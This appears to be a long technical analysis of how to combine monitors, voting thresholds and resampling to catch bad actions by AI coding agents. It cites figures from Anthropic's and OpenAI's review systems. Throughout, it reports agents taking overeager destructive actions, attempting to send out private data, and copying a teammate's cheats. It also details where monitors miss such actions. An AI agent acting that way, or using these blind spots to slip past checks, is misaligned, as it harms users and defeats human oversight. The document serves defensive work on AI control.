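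In one of the tasks, monitors could check separate sources. An agent proposes to delete a copy of a database. A monitoring service wrongly reports that nobody is querying the copy, while network traffic and the database's transaction records show active users. Three monitors that read only the service's report have no basis for disagreement. If one of them queries the database directly, the stale report alone can no longer mislead all three.

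The best evidence from real models concerns missing rather than false information. Claude Code's monitor missed far fewer unauthorised actions once Yang and colleagues gave it the relevant rules. Under the any-flag rule, a set of monitors that includes this one can't miss more than it does alone. These points are a reason not to separate the monitors' sources by withholding information. In He and Yu's tasks, each correct source was enough on its own to judge the action, but where no single source is enough, giving each monitor a different part of the information could make all of them miss more.

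Each monitor should also reach its verdict before seeing the others'. In Vaid's experiments on teams of agents, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The experiments show that models that behave well alone can become highly dependent once they see one another's work, although copying a shortcut is different from copying a verdict.

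### Different kinds of check

Monitors can differ in method as well as in information. A model reading a command can misread an unusual one, while a software test runs the result and compares it with what should have happened. A rule matches a fixed pattern, so a persuasive explanation in the agent's record doesn't affect it. A permission limit blocks any action outside the agent's permissions without judging whether the action is an error.

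Engineers call this functional diversity. Aircraft, for example, carry instruments that estimate speed or altitude using different physical principles. The railway experiment is the best measurement of the benefit here, because it compared two kinds of check on the same faults. Its participants were people, though, and none of the studies of AI models above makes an equally direct comparison. It is reasonable to expect similar gains when one of the two checks is a model, but the 18.9% figure can't be applied to that case.

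Different kinds of checks can still fail for the same reason. If the person who wrote the tests misunderstood which files the agent may change, and the monitor's instructions contain the same misunderstanding, both will pass the same bad action. Completely separating the people who build the checks also has a drawback. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report that Airbus used diverse software in several of its aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing reasoned that keeping the teams apart would restrict communication between software and system engineers, which is an important protection against mistakes in the requirements.

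### When a weaker monitor is worth adding

An operator who insists on a different kind of monitor may have to accept a worse one. The second-best model from another company may miss more errors than a second copy of the best model, and a fixed rule will usually miss more than either. This is a serious objection to combining different monitors, since the least correlated pairs in Gorbett and colleagues' data were weak.

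Candidates for a second monitor are best compared by their miss rates on the errors that the first monitor missed, rather than on all errors, because a second monitor matters only on those the first missed. In the railway experiment, a functional test was a better addition to a code check than a second code check was. Of the faults that one code check had missed, a functional test missed 44% and a second code check missed 57%, even though functional tests missed more of all faults (48%) than code checks did (43%).

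Suppose the first monitor misses 20% of bad actions and the operator could add a similar one that also misses 20%. The table shows the largest share of bad actions that a less similar monitor could miss on its own and still do as well in the pair as the similar one, according to the two-monitor formula.

| Correlation between the two similar monitors | Their joint miss rate | Break-even miss rate, independent second monitor | Break-even miss rate, second monitor with correlation 0.1 |
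|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 52% | about 42% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 36% | about 27% |
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 24% | about 17% |

A diverse monitor can be much worse than a similar one and still be the better choice if similar monitors share many of their errors, but only slightly worse if their errors are already nearly independent. In the bottom right cell, the diverse monitor would have to be more accurate than the similar one, because its correlation with the first monitor is higher. False alarms further limit how much worse it can be, since a weak monitor can catch more errors simply by flagging more of everything.

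Putting more effort into the weaker method can also make combining the two methods better than using the stronger one twice. Littlewood and colleagues proved that if using either method twice would be equally effective, using one of each is always better, as long as different faults are hard for each method to find. In their experiment, the extra effort might have meant giving the testers more time. For an agent, it could mean running more tests or letting a weaker model reason for longer.

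To find out whether the exchange is worthwhile, an operator can start by measuring each monitor's miss rate on each type of error. Littlewood and colleagues divided the railway faults into those involving the labels for trains' routes and all others. Code checkers missed 70% of the label faults and 33% of the others, while testers missed 29% and 55%. From these four figures, they estimated that one code check and one test would together leave 18.8% of faults, almost exactly the 18.9% from the full data. For two code checks, the same approach gave 20.7% instead of 24.4%, because it ignored differences in difficulty within each type. An operator who uses such averages may therefore underestimate how much a different method adds.

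## False alarms and how many flags should stop an action

When any single flag stops an action, false alarms build up. An operator can avoid most of them by requiring two or more flags, but a bad action that only one monitor flags then gets through.

### One flag or two

Suppose five independent monitors each miss 20% of bad actions and flag 0.4% of acceptable ones. As before, the agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are bad. An acceptable action passes all five monitors with probability 0.996⁵, or 98.02%. The any-flag rule stops the other 1.98%, or about 19,800 acceptable actions, which is 198 for each bad one.

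If stopping an action takes two flags, a bad action gets through when at most one monitor flags it. The probability of this is 0.2⁵ + 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴, or 0.67%. A false alarm now requires two monitors to wrongly flag the same action, which happens on only 0.016% of acceptable actions.

| Flags needed | Bad actions missed | False alarms in a million actions | False alarms per bad action |
|---|---|---|---|
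| One monitor alone | 20% | 4,000 | 40 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.03% | 19,800 | 198 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.67% | 159 | 1.6 |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| 5 of 5 | 67% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Requiring two flags out of five produces about a thirtieth of the misses and a twenty-fifth of the false alarms of a single monitor. The choice between one flag and two is harder. These rules differ only on actions that get exactly one flag, which include about 19,700 acceptable actions and, on average, 0.64 bad ones. Stopping them adds about 31,000 false alarms for each additional bad action caught, far more than the average of 198.

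If exactly one of these five monitors flags an action, that is weak evidence that the action is fine. Only 0.64% of bad actions get exactly one flag, compared with 2.0% of acceptable ones, because a typical bad action gets four. This would not hold for specialised monitors. If one monitor looks only for data loss and the other four look for other problems, a bad deletion would usually get only one flag, and a rule that needs two flags would not stop it.

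### Correlated misses and correlated false alarms

The table below shows the results when the five monitors are not independent. It uses the beta distribution from the calculation for repeated checks to model both how the miss rate varies among bad actions and how the false alarm rate varies among acceptable ones.

| Correlation | Missed, one flag needed | False alarms per bad action, one flag | Missed, two flags needed | False alarms per bad action, two flags |
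|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 198 | 0.67% | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.14% | 180 | 1.5% | 18 |
| 0.2 | 1.1% | 141 | 4.7% | 42 |

Correlated misses make both rules worse. Correlated false alarms slightly help the any-flag rule, because several mistaken flags on the same action stop it only once, but they remove most of the advantage of requiring two flags. Even a correlation of 0.05 raises false alarms under the two-flag rule from 1.6 to 18 per bad action, and a correlation of 0.2 raises them to 42, about as many as one monitor produces alone. False alarms could easily be correlated in practice, since some acceptable commands, such as a large deletion the user asked for, look dangerous to almost any monitor.

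Correlation also makes a lone flag more informative. If both correlations are 0.2, stopping actions with exactly one flag causes about 2,700 false alarms for each additional bad action caught, compared with 31,000 when there is no correlation. An operator who assumes independence will expect too much from a two-flag rule and may dismiss lone flags too readily.

Radio engineers also have to choose how many votes are enough when several receivers vote on whether a frequency is in use. In *Robust Cooperative Spectrum Sensing for Disaster Relief Networks in Correlated Environments* (2009), that number depends on how well each receiver performs, how correlated their decisions are and how many false alarms are acceptable. No fixed rule, such as a majority, is right for every set of monitors.

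### Combining scores

Counting flags ignores how high each monitor's score was. Suppose five monitors each rate how suspicious an action is from 0 to 1, and flag it at 0.5 or above. An action with five scores of 0.45 gets no flags, while an action with one score of 0.55 and four of 0.01 gets one, although the first is probably more worrying.

The best way to combine scores is to compute their likelihood ratio, the probability of those scores if the action is bad divided by their probability if it is acceptable. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, stopping every action whose ratio exceeds some limit gives the lowest miss rate possible at the resulting false alarm rate. For independent monitors, the overall ratio is the product of the individual ratios.

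The same method works when monitors return only flags. In the example, a flag multiplies the odds that an action is bad by 0.8/0.004, or 200, and a pass multiplies them by 0.2/0.996, or about 0.2. If the monitors differ in quality, their flags get different weights. *Distributed Detection of a Non-cooperative Target via Generalized Locally-optimum Approaches* (2016), a paper on sensor networks, treats weighting by these ratios as the optimal rule and counting flags as a substitute that does not require knowing each sensor's performance.

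Adding up monitors' scores instead of counting their flags can greatly reduce misses. Suppose each monitor's scores follow one bell curve for acceptable actions and another of the same width for bad ones, far enough apart to give a 0.4% false alarm rate and a 20% miss rate. If the operator adds up five independent scores and sets the limit to match the false alarm rate of the two-flag rule, the miss rate is about 0.0013%, compared with 0.67% for counting flags. This 500-fold improvement is only an illustration, because real scores are unlikely to follow a bell curve that far into its tails. It also depends heavily on the scores being independent. With a correlation of 0.2 between them, the miss rate rises to 1.3%.

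An operator needs labelled examples to learn what each score means, but the method can otherwise be simple. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues raised an alarm when an external model's score crossed a single threshold, which they calibrated to control the risk of error. This method was competitive with more advanced monitors that test the accumulating evidence at each step, both on mathematical reasoning and on prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers.

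### The Chernoff–Stein lemma

The Chernoff–Stein lemma gives the rate at which misses can fall as an operator adds independent monitors without allowing more false alarms. Let P be the distribution of a monitor's output on acceptable actions and Q its distribution on bad ones. Their relative entropy, D(P‖Q), is the average of ln(P/Q) over acceptable actions, and it is larger when the two kinds of action are easier to tell apart. With k independent monitors of this kind and a fixed limit on the false alarm rate, the lowest achievable miss rate falls roughly as e⁻ᵏᴰ, where D is D(P‖Q). *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) notes that this long-run rate is the same whatever the limit is.

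For the monitors in the example, D is 0.004 × ln(0.004/0.8) + 0.996 × ln(0.996/0.2), or about 1.58, so each additional monitor eventually divides the misses by e¹·⁵⁸, or about 4.8. The any-flag rule divides them by five, but its false alarms keep accumulating. An operator who requires more flags as the number of monitors grows can prevent that accumulation and still get nearly the same reduction in misses in the long run.

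The long-run rate is a poor predictor of the miss rate with only five monitors. Dividing by 4.8 five times would give a miss rate of 0.04%, but the two-flag rule misses 0.67% of bad actions. The lemma also applies only when the false alarm limit is fixed. If the operator tightens the limit too fast while adding monitors, the miss rate approaches 100%. Requiring all five monitors to flag an action is a small-scale example, and it misses 67% of bad actions.

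Dependence between outputs changes the exponent and can eliminate it. Abou Faycal, Fahs and Issa (2025), in *The Generalized Chernoff–Stein Lemma, Applications and Examples*, replace kD with the relative entropy between the joint distributions of all the outputs. Misses still fall exponentially in this relative entropy if it keeps growing and the evidence stays close enough to its average. The paper proves that it grows in proportion to the number of observations for certain correlated signals over time. Observations far apart in time are nearly independent in those signals, but monitors that all read the same command have no such separation.

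If a share π of bad actions looks exactly like acceptable ones to every monitor, the joint relative entropy cannot exceed ln(1/π), however many monitors there are, and the miss rate cannot fall below π × (1 − the false alarm rate). In the earlier common-shock example, π was 5.9%, so no way of combining the scores would reduce misses much below 5.9%.

*Sensor Configuration and Activation for Field Detection in Large Sensor Arrays* analyses a less extreme case, in which many sensors measure one shared random signal and each adds its own noise. With n sensors, the miss rate falls towards zero only in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many sensors. The rate falls this slowly because the shared signal is sometimes so close to zero that hardly any sensor can detect it. But when the signal is weaker than the noise, a moderate correlation between the sensors' signals can be better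 than none, because several sensors then measure nearly the same thing and their noise averages out.

### Voting thresholds in committees of 28 models

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) measured how much the choice of threshold matters for real models. They asked 28 models, 20 of them open-weight, to approve or reject 1,557 items with known answers, roughly half of which were bad. The items were factual claims, mathematical solutions, short programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model judged every item four times, which gave 174,384 votes.

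Li and Hai estimated error rates and correlations from half of the items and tested thresholds on the other half. They scored a committee by the share of good items it rejected plus κ times the share of bad items it approved. The weight κ is the odds that an item is bad, multiplied by how many times worse it is to approve a bad item than to reject a good one. If one action in 10,000 is bad, κ = 1 means that a miss is about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. They tried values of κ from 0.25 to 4.

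| How the threshold was chosen | Average loss, multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 60.25 |
| Lowest expected loss, assuming independence | 52.50 |
| Lowest expected loss, using measured correlations | 50.77 |

Taking costs into account therefore provided about 82% of the improvement over majority voting, and modelling the correlations provided the rest. Modelling the correlations added 1.73 points (95% interval 0.68 to 2.33) and changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases. An operator who has not yet estimated the costs of misses and false alarms should probably do that before modelling correlations.

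In Li and Hai's mathematical model, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than approval with one dissenter if errors are more correlated on bad items than on good ones. They give an example with nine judges who each approve 75% of good items and 25% of bad ones. When the judges' errors on good items are nearly independent, at least one judge usually rejects a good item by mistake, but a strongly shared error on a bad item may lead all nine to approve it. A rule that requires at least k approvals cannot accept an item with eight approvals and reject one with nine, so simple counting is not the best rule in such cases.

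That example is calculated, whereas in the measured votes the difference was small on average. Between open-weight models from different families, the correlation of the hidden scores was about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones, although individual pairs differed more. The effect also requires judges that often reject good items, and each of the five monitors in the earlier example passes 98% of acceptable actions. Even if their misses had a correlation of 0.2 and their false alarms were independent, all five would pass only 1.1% of bad actions, so unanimous approval would still be strong evidence that an action is acceptable.

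Larger committees helped little. Going from 3 models to 25 lowered the loss from 0.245 to 0.194 on factual claims but raised it from 0.895 to 0.921 on mathematics. The judges had to answer in one word without reasoning, and many were small, so larger monitors that can reason before answering should do better. The study did not test how thresholds perform when bad items are as rare as an agent's bad actions.

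### Anthropic's two-stage review

Claude Code's two-stage review in effect requires two flags to stop an action, because the second stage can overrule the first's flags. Both stages used Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic published the review's error rates in March 2026. The first stage answers yes or no in a single token, without reasoning, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. The second gets the same input but reasons before deciding.

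| Test set | Size | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on employees' ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on synthetic attempts to send out private data | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but also about 11% of its correct flags on the overeager actions. If one action in 10,000 is bad, the second stage would prevent about 81,000 false alarms per million actions and let through about ten more bad actions. The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it is based on only about nine misses, and its 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The larger synthetic set gives firmer evidence that the second stage increases misses.

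In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this with different instructions but found none whose benefits outweighed their drawbacks. Asking the user might work better in these cases, because the missing fact is what the user wanted. Anthropic's current documentation lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default monitor, so today's error rates may differ from those in the table.

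### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and blocks network access. Auto-review is a second agent that judges Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of its use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 (7.2%) went to review. The reviewer denied seven, about 1% of those it reviewed and 0.07% of all actions. After four denials the agent continued by a safer path, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

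Most of those seven denials may have been false alarms. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. If the users were right, its false alarm rate was 0.9%, which would produce six or seven denials in 720 reviews. The reviewer also missed 9.7% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour. That figure doesn't cover harmful actions inside the sandbox, because they never reach the reviewer.

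After a denial, the agent receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same result through a workaround. It must find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse. If a review times out, Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone does not show that the action is unsafe.

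### What a false alarm costs

The number of flags that should stop an action depends on what happens after a flag, because the effect of a false alarm can range from a few seconds of extra computing to an abandoned task.

| Response to a flag | Cost of a false alarm | Effect if the flag was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Block and return the reason | One retry, or a failed task if there is no other way | The action does not run unless a later attempt passes |
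| Ask a person | A wait and some of the person's attention | Depends on the person's decision |
| Check further | Another model call and a short wait | The further check may overrule the flag |
| Log | Storage and time to read the log | The action runs |

Blocking an action by mistake does little harm when the agent can recover. Anthropic says a false alarm in Claude Code usually leads to a single retry. If each false alarm ended the session instead, even a 0.4% rate would be a serious problem on long tasks. The operator could also have the agent sample a new action to replace the flagged one.

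Asking a person is usually a much bigger burden. At 30 seconds per question, the any-flag rule in the example takes up about 165 hours of attention per million actions, compared with about 80 minutes for the two-flag rule. People also give worse answers when they are asked often, as did the professional testers who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Some users avoid the questions. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had told Codex to allow every command beginning with "python", which lets through almost any Python code an agent might write.

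Whether a lone flag should stop an action depends on these costs. In the independent example, stopping every action with a lone flag causes about 31,000 false alarms for each additional bad action caught. If each false alarm leads to a retry that costs one cent, stopping is worthwhile when a bad action would do more than about $300 of damage. If each one takes 50 cents of someone's time, the damage has to exceed about $15,000. Logging costs so little that a lone flag is almost always worth recording, but logging alone does not prevent an irreversible action.

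An earlier OpenAI tool shows how the response to a flag affects the threshold. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), a flag is a comment on proposed code that a programmer has to read. The paper values a comment as the chance that it is correct times the benefit of a correct comment, minus the effort of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. The team deliberately accepted more missed bugs to keep the comments reliable, because people stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of comments. The any-flag rule in the example would raise far too many false alarms for this purpose, since only about 0.5% of the actions it stops are bad.

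An operator can also block any action with two or more flags and send those with exactly one flag to a further check. If that check performs as well as Anthropic's second stage did on flagged actions, and its errors are independent of the five monitors' errors, the system misses 0.10% of bad actions and raises about 11 false alarms per bad action. That is a seventh of the misses under the two-flag rule and about an eighteenth of the false alarms under the any-flag rule. Only 2% of actions need the further check.

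### Latency, computing cost and the order of checks

Each model check before an action also makes the agent wait. According to Anthropic's documentation, a check adds a round trip to the model and uses tokens for part of the session's record and the proposed action. Five monitors that run in parallel take only as long as the slowest, but the operator pays for all five. If they run one after another, the operator can stop at the first flag, but this saves almost nothing under the any-flag rule, because 98% of acceptable actions pass every monitor and so need all five checks.

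Running cheap checks first saves money only if actions that pass them can skip further review. If a quick check costs one unit, a careful one costs 20, and the quick one flags 8.5% of actions, the average cost per action is 1 + 0.085 × 20, or 2.7 units, compared with 20 if every action is reviewed carefully. Anthropic reduces the cost further by giving both stages the same input apart from the final instruction, so the second can reuse nearly all of the first's processing. Fixed rules and sandboxes cost even less, because most routine actions then need no model check.

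The careful check never sees the actions that the quick check passes, so the quick check should miss few bad actions, even if it raises many false alarms for the careful check to remove. Trębacz and colleagues' results for code review suggest this division of labour is reasonable. Even with a small computing budget, their reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed, and additional computing mostly reduced false alarms. However, when the budget was small, its performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code, so an operator should measure the quick check's misses on the agent's own actions.

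## Resampling the agent's own action

Resampling makes the agent choose again in the same situation, several times if necessary. An operator can compare the original action with the new samples and flag it if they disagree, run the most common action among the samples, or use a new sample to replace an action that a monitor has flagged. All three methods work best against errors that the agent makes only occasionally in a given situation. When the agent nearly always proposes something bad, comparison often fails, and the other two can do harm.

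The operator has to collect the draws before running any of them, because redrawing can't undo an action such as emailing a customer. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, also points out that repeated runs are no longer independent if they share a database that earlier runs have changed. An operator can therefore usually redraw only the next action, unless each run gets its own copy of the environment. Some researchers have also tested resampling on agents they assume mean harm, which is a different problem from accidental error.

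### Comparing an action with fresh draws

Suppose an agent in a particular situation proposes a certain bad action with probability q. If it has just done so, five fresh draws will all repeat the action with probability q⁵. If q is 1%, that probability is one in ten billion, and 95% of the time none of the five draws repeats the action. If q is 90%, all five repeat it 59% of the time, so the operator sees complete agreement on a mistake.

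The base rate does not show which case applies. The 100 bad actions in the million-action example could come from 10,000 situations in which the agent errs 1% of the time, or from about 111 in which it errs 90% of the time. The table compares two policies for situations with one acceptable action and one bad one. The operator either flags an action unless five fresh draws all repeat it, or runs whichever action appears in at least three of five draws.

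| Chance of the error in each situation | Situations that produce 100 bad actions | Bad actions missed by comparison | Bad actions run after a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | almost 0 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.001 | 8.6 |
| 50% | 200 | 3 | 100 |
| 90% | 111 | 59 | 110 |

Comparison is therefore good at catching slips, such as a mistyped path, but much worse at catching misunderstandings. Every draw starts from the same record, so an agent that has misread an instruction will probably misread it again. Several errors in Anthropic's log sound like misunderstandings, including the misread instruction that led an agent to delete remote branches.

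Comparison also raises many false alarms when there is more than one good way to proceed. If an agent chooses one acceptable action 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, at least one of five fresh draws will differ from the original in 74% of cases. The operator could instead flag an action only when fewer than three of the five draws match it. This lowers the false alarm rate to 23%, but an error that the agent makes 90% of the time is caught less than 1% of the time, compared with 41% when any mismatch raises a flag.

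Drawing five extra samples for every action would multiply the number of draws by six, so it makes sense to resample only actions that are hard to undo. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. If an operator could identify those calls in advance, resampling them alone would add about 4% to the number of draws.

### Agreement between runs

Researchers first used agreement between samples for answering questions rather than for choosing actions. In self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model writes several chains of reasoning and the most common final answer is chosen. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) describes two later methods that use disagreement as a warning. SelfCheckGPT uses disagreement between samples to detect invented statements, and semantic uncertainty groups answers by meaning, so that two wordings of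 one answer count as agreement. The usual measure for such groups is semantic entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. It is 0 if all the answers mean the same and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings.

Mehta tested whether agreement is as useful for agents. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, using tools to find and read documents. The table gives the accuracy of one run and of a vote among three. Its last two columns treat agreement as a monitor that passes an answer only if all three runs give it. They are calculated from Mehta's figures for how often the runs agreed and how often the agreed answer was right.

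| Model | One run correct | Vote of three correct | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 26% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 32% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 41% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 62% | 34% |

Voting hardly helped. Mehta attributes this to early wrong steps, which commit the agent to a wrong path and which other runs often repeat. Disagreement was a more useful warning, at least for the first three models, but a false alarm rate of about a third is far too high for a rule that stops actions. That rate could still be acceptable if disagreement only triggered a further check that takes little compute. Single actions may also vary less than the outcomes of whole runs, which would reduce false alarms.

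Agreement was a better sign that an answer was right than the models' own confidence. When Mehta asked three of the models to rate their certainty, the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as random guessing would.

Better models can also make more consistent errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 61% of its errors on questions where its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, compared with 25% for Llama. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but a better agent won't necessarily be easier to check by resampling.

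### Deciding whether two actions match

On hard questions in Mehta's data, about 30% of the consistent answers that the scoring program marked wrong were right but worded differently, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". An operator who compares actions must also decide which differences matter. If the matching is too strict, harmless differences raise false alarms, and if it is too loose, a bad action can pass as a copy of a good one.

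The simplest way to check whether two proposed actions are the same is to standardise their text before comparing them. In *Don't Overthink It*, Sethi (2026) counted two actions as the same if they matched after a program had put them in lower case, removed punctuation and evened out the spacing. That is fine for short moves in a household game, but it could be dangerous for shell commands. `rm -r ./build` deletes a folder inside the current one, while `rm -r /build` deletes one at the top of the file system, yet this method would count them as the same because they differ only by a full stop.

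For tool calls, a program can separate the tool's name from its arguments, so that the arguments' order and spacing no longer matter. It can then replace each file path with the full path and each contact's name with a unique identifier. Free text, such as the body of an email, is harder to compare. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes Universal Self-Consistency, in which a model judges which outputs agree. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) warns that if the agent and the judge come from the same model family, the judge's biases could lead it to group wrong answers with right ones.

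*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured which parts of a tool call vary between runs. Six models each performed 19 office tasks ten times, using simulated tools. The sequences of tools were similar from run to run, averaging 0.87 on a scale where 1 is identical, but the arguments overlapped by only 0.69. Where the sequences were most stable, 90% of runs were correct, compared with 61% elsewhere. Variation in the arguments was not significantly related to correctness.

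Checking that the tools' names match is not enough. In Yagubyan's tasks, such as finding contacts and scheduling meetings, two search phrases often lead to the same result, but deleting the wrong branch uses the same tool as deleting the right one. A sensible compromise is to ignore differences in search terms but require an exact match on arguments that specify what to delete, where to send something or how much to pay.

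### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake. The player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. A model that gets 1% of moves wrong would typically fail after about 100 moves.

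Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. The prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place. The model returned a move and the resulting position, which both went into the next call. It saw none of the earlier history, so that history could not confuse it.

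For each move, the system drew answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose the right answer has probability p and there is a single wrong answer with probability 1 − p. Any sequence of votes that the right answer wins contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong turns it into a sequence that the wrong answer wins, with a probability ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times as large. The right answer therefore wins with probability:

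pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The chance of getting every move right is this figure raised to the power of the number of moves. The table shows the lead needed for a 95% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves, and the average number of draws per move, which is about k/(2p − 1).

| Chance that one draw is wrong | Lead needed | Average draws per move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
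| 40% | 42 | 210 |

The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain practical as long as each draw is usually right. Small steps also matter, because if one call had to make many moves, two calls would rarely agree on the entire sequence, and the number of calls needed would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call.

Meyerson and colleagues also discarded any answer that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format, and sampled another. About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with around one in 1,000 shorter ones. Long answers were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. The main benefit was fewer correlated errors. When the system accepted long answers and repaired bad formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than if errors had been independent.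 Discarding those answers removed some of this excess.

With a lead of three, the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The first few votes decided nearly every move, but move 10,241 took 18. Since voting stops at a lead of three, at least eight of those votes must have been wrong. If each vote had a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, that would practically never happen, even in a million moves. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues published, the model misread the list of disks on one peg and mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk. The researchers later drew more answers and confirmed that the right move's lead kept growing.

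### When the likeliest answer is wrong

Move 10,241 came out right because the correct answer was still the most likely. If the right answer has a 40% probability and a single wrong answer has 60%, requiring a lead of three selects the right answer only 23% of the time, which is worse than the 40% from a single draw. Requiring a lead of ten selects it less than 2% of the time.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. They gave each move to a separate call and used the same voting rule with a lead of three. With 11 pieces a side, voting raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 14% to 76%. With 13 a side, the model never succeeded, although that puzzle takes only 195 moves. It was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few, which an average error rate would not have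 revealed.

When several draws disagreed on a move, Pushkin and Abbé had the model plan eight moves at a time, from both the current position and the previous one, and counted each plan's choice for the current move as a vote. Looking ahead this way raised o4-mini's success rate on the 13-piece puzzle to 76%. They also found that different models struggled with largely different moves, so draws from a second model might help where more draws from the first would not.

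Ordinary agent work lacks much of what made voting succeed on the Towers of Hanoi. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, divided the task into steps in advance and could count votes by exact match. They acknowledge that finding a strategy is a different problem from carrying one out, and that it's unclear which important tasks can be divided into small enough steps. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where the system also had to divide up the task, but these problems still have one right answer.

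Open-ended work often has several acceptable actions. If an agent has ten acceptable actions with a probability of 9% each and one bad action with 10%, the bad one is the most likely single action and tends to win a vote among resampled actions. Better recognition of equivalent actions can help if the ten are versions of the same action, but not if they are different plans.

Small tests on agents have been less encouraging. In Sethi's household game, an agent had to find an object and put it in the right place. At each step, the program drew several candidate actions and chose one by vote. A small Qwen model completed 36.7% of tasks whether the program drew one, four or eight actions per step, although eight draws used eight times as many model calls as one. Steps with high agreement more often belonged to successful runs, but voting didn't improve the outcome. The model may have been too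 weak for the task.

### Replacing a flagged action

An operator can also leave the agent's choices alone until a monitor flags one, then have the agent draw another action and send that to the monitor too. Let q be the chance that a draw is bad, m the monitor's miss rate and f its false alarm rate. A draw is bad and passes with probability qm. It is acceptable and passes with probability (1 − q)(1 − f). Otherwise, the monitor flags it and the process starts again with the same probabilities. The share of accepted actions that are bad is therefore:

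qm / (qm + (1 − q)(1 − f))

Allowing more redraws does not lower this share, because the formula does not depend on their number. If q is 1%, m is 20% and f is 2%, only 0.2% of accepted actions are bad, a fifth of the rate without a monitor. If q is 90%, the share is 65%, even though the monitor catches four out of five bad actions. The table shows the results for q = 90% when the operator limits the number of redraws and a person decides once the agent reaches the limit.

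| Draws allowed | A bad action runs | An acceptable action runs | A person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 10% | 72% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| 10 | 62% | 34% | 4% |
| No limit | 65% | 35% | 0% |

Each extra draw makes it more likely that some action will run, raising the probability by the same factor for bad and acceptable actions. Unlimited redrawing is therefore much more dangerous here than stopping at the first flag.

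*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same limit for systems that sample many solutions and submit one that a verifier accepts. The chance of submitting a correct solution rises with the number of samples, but only up to the share of accepted solutions that are correct. Real verifiers also make the same errors as each other. In one set of competition mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges.

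Checking each draw several times and taking a majority vote does not reliably solve the problem. Iyengar proved that voting lowers the limit whenever it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. Real AI judges met this condition on the mathematics problems but not on a set of graduate-level science questions.

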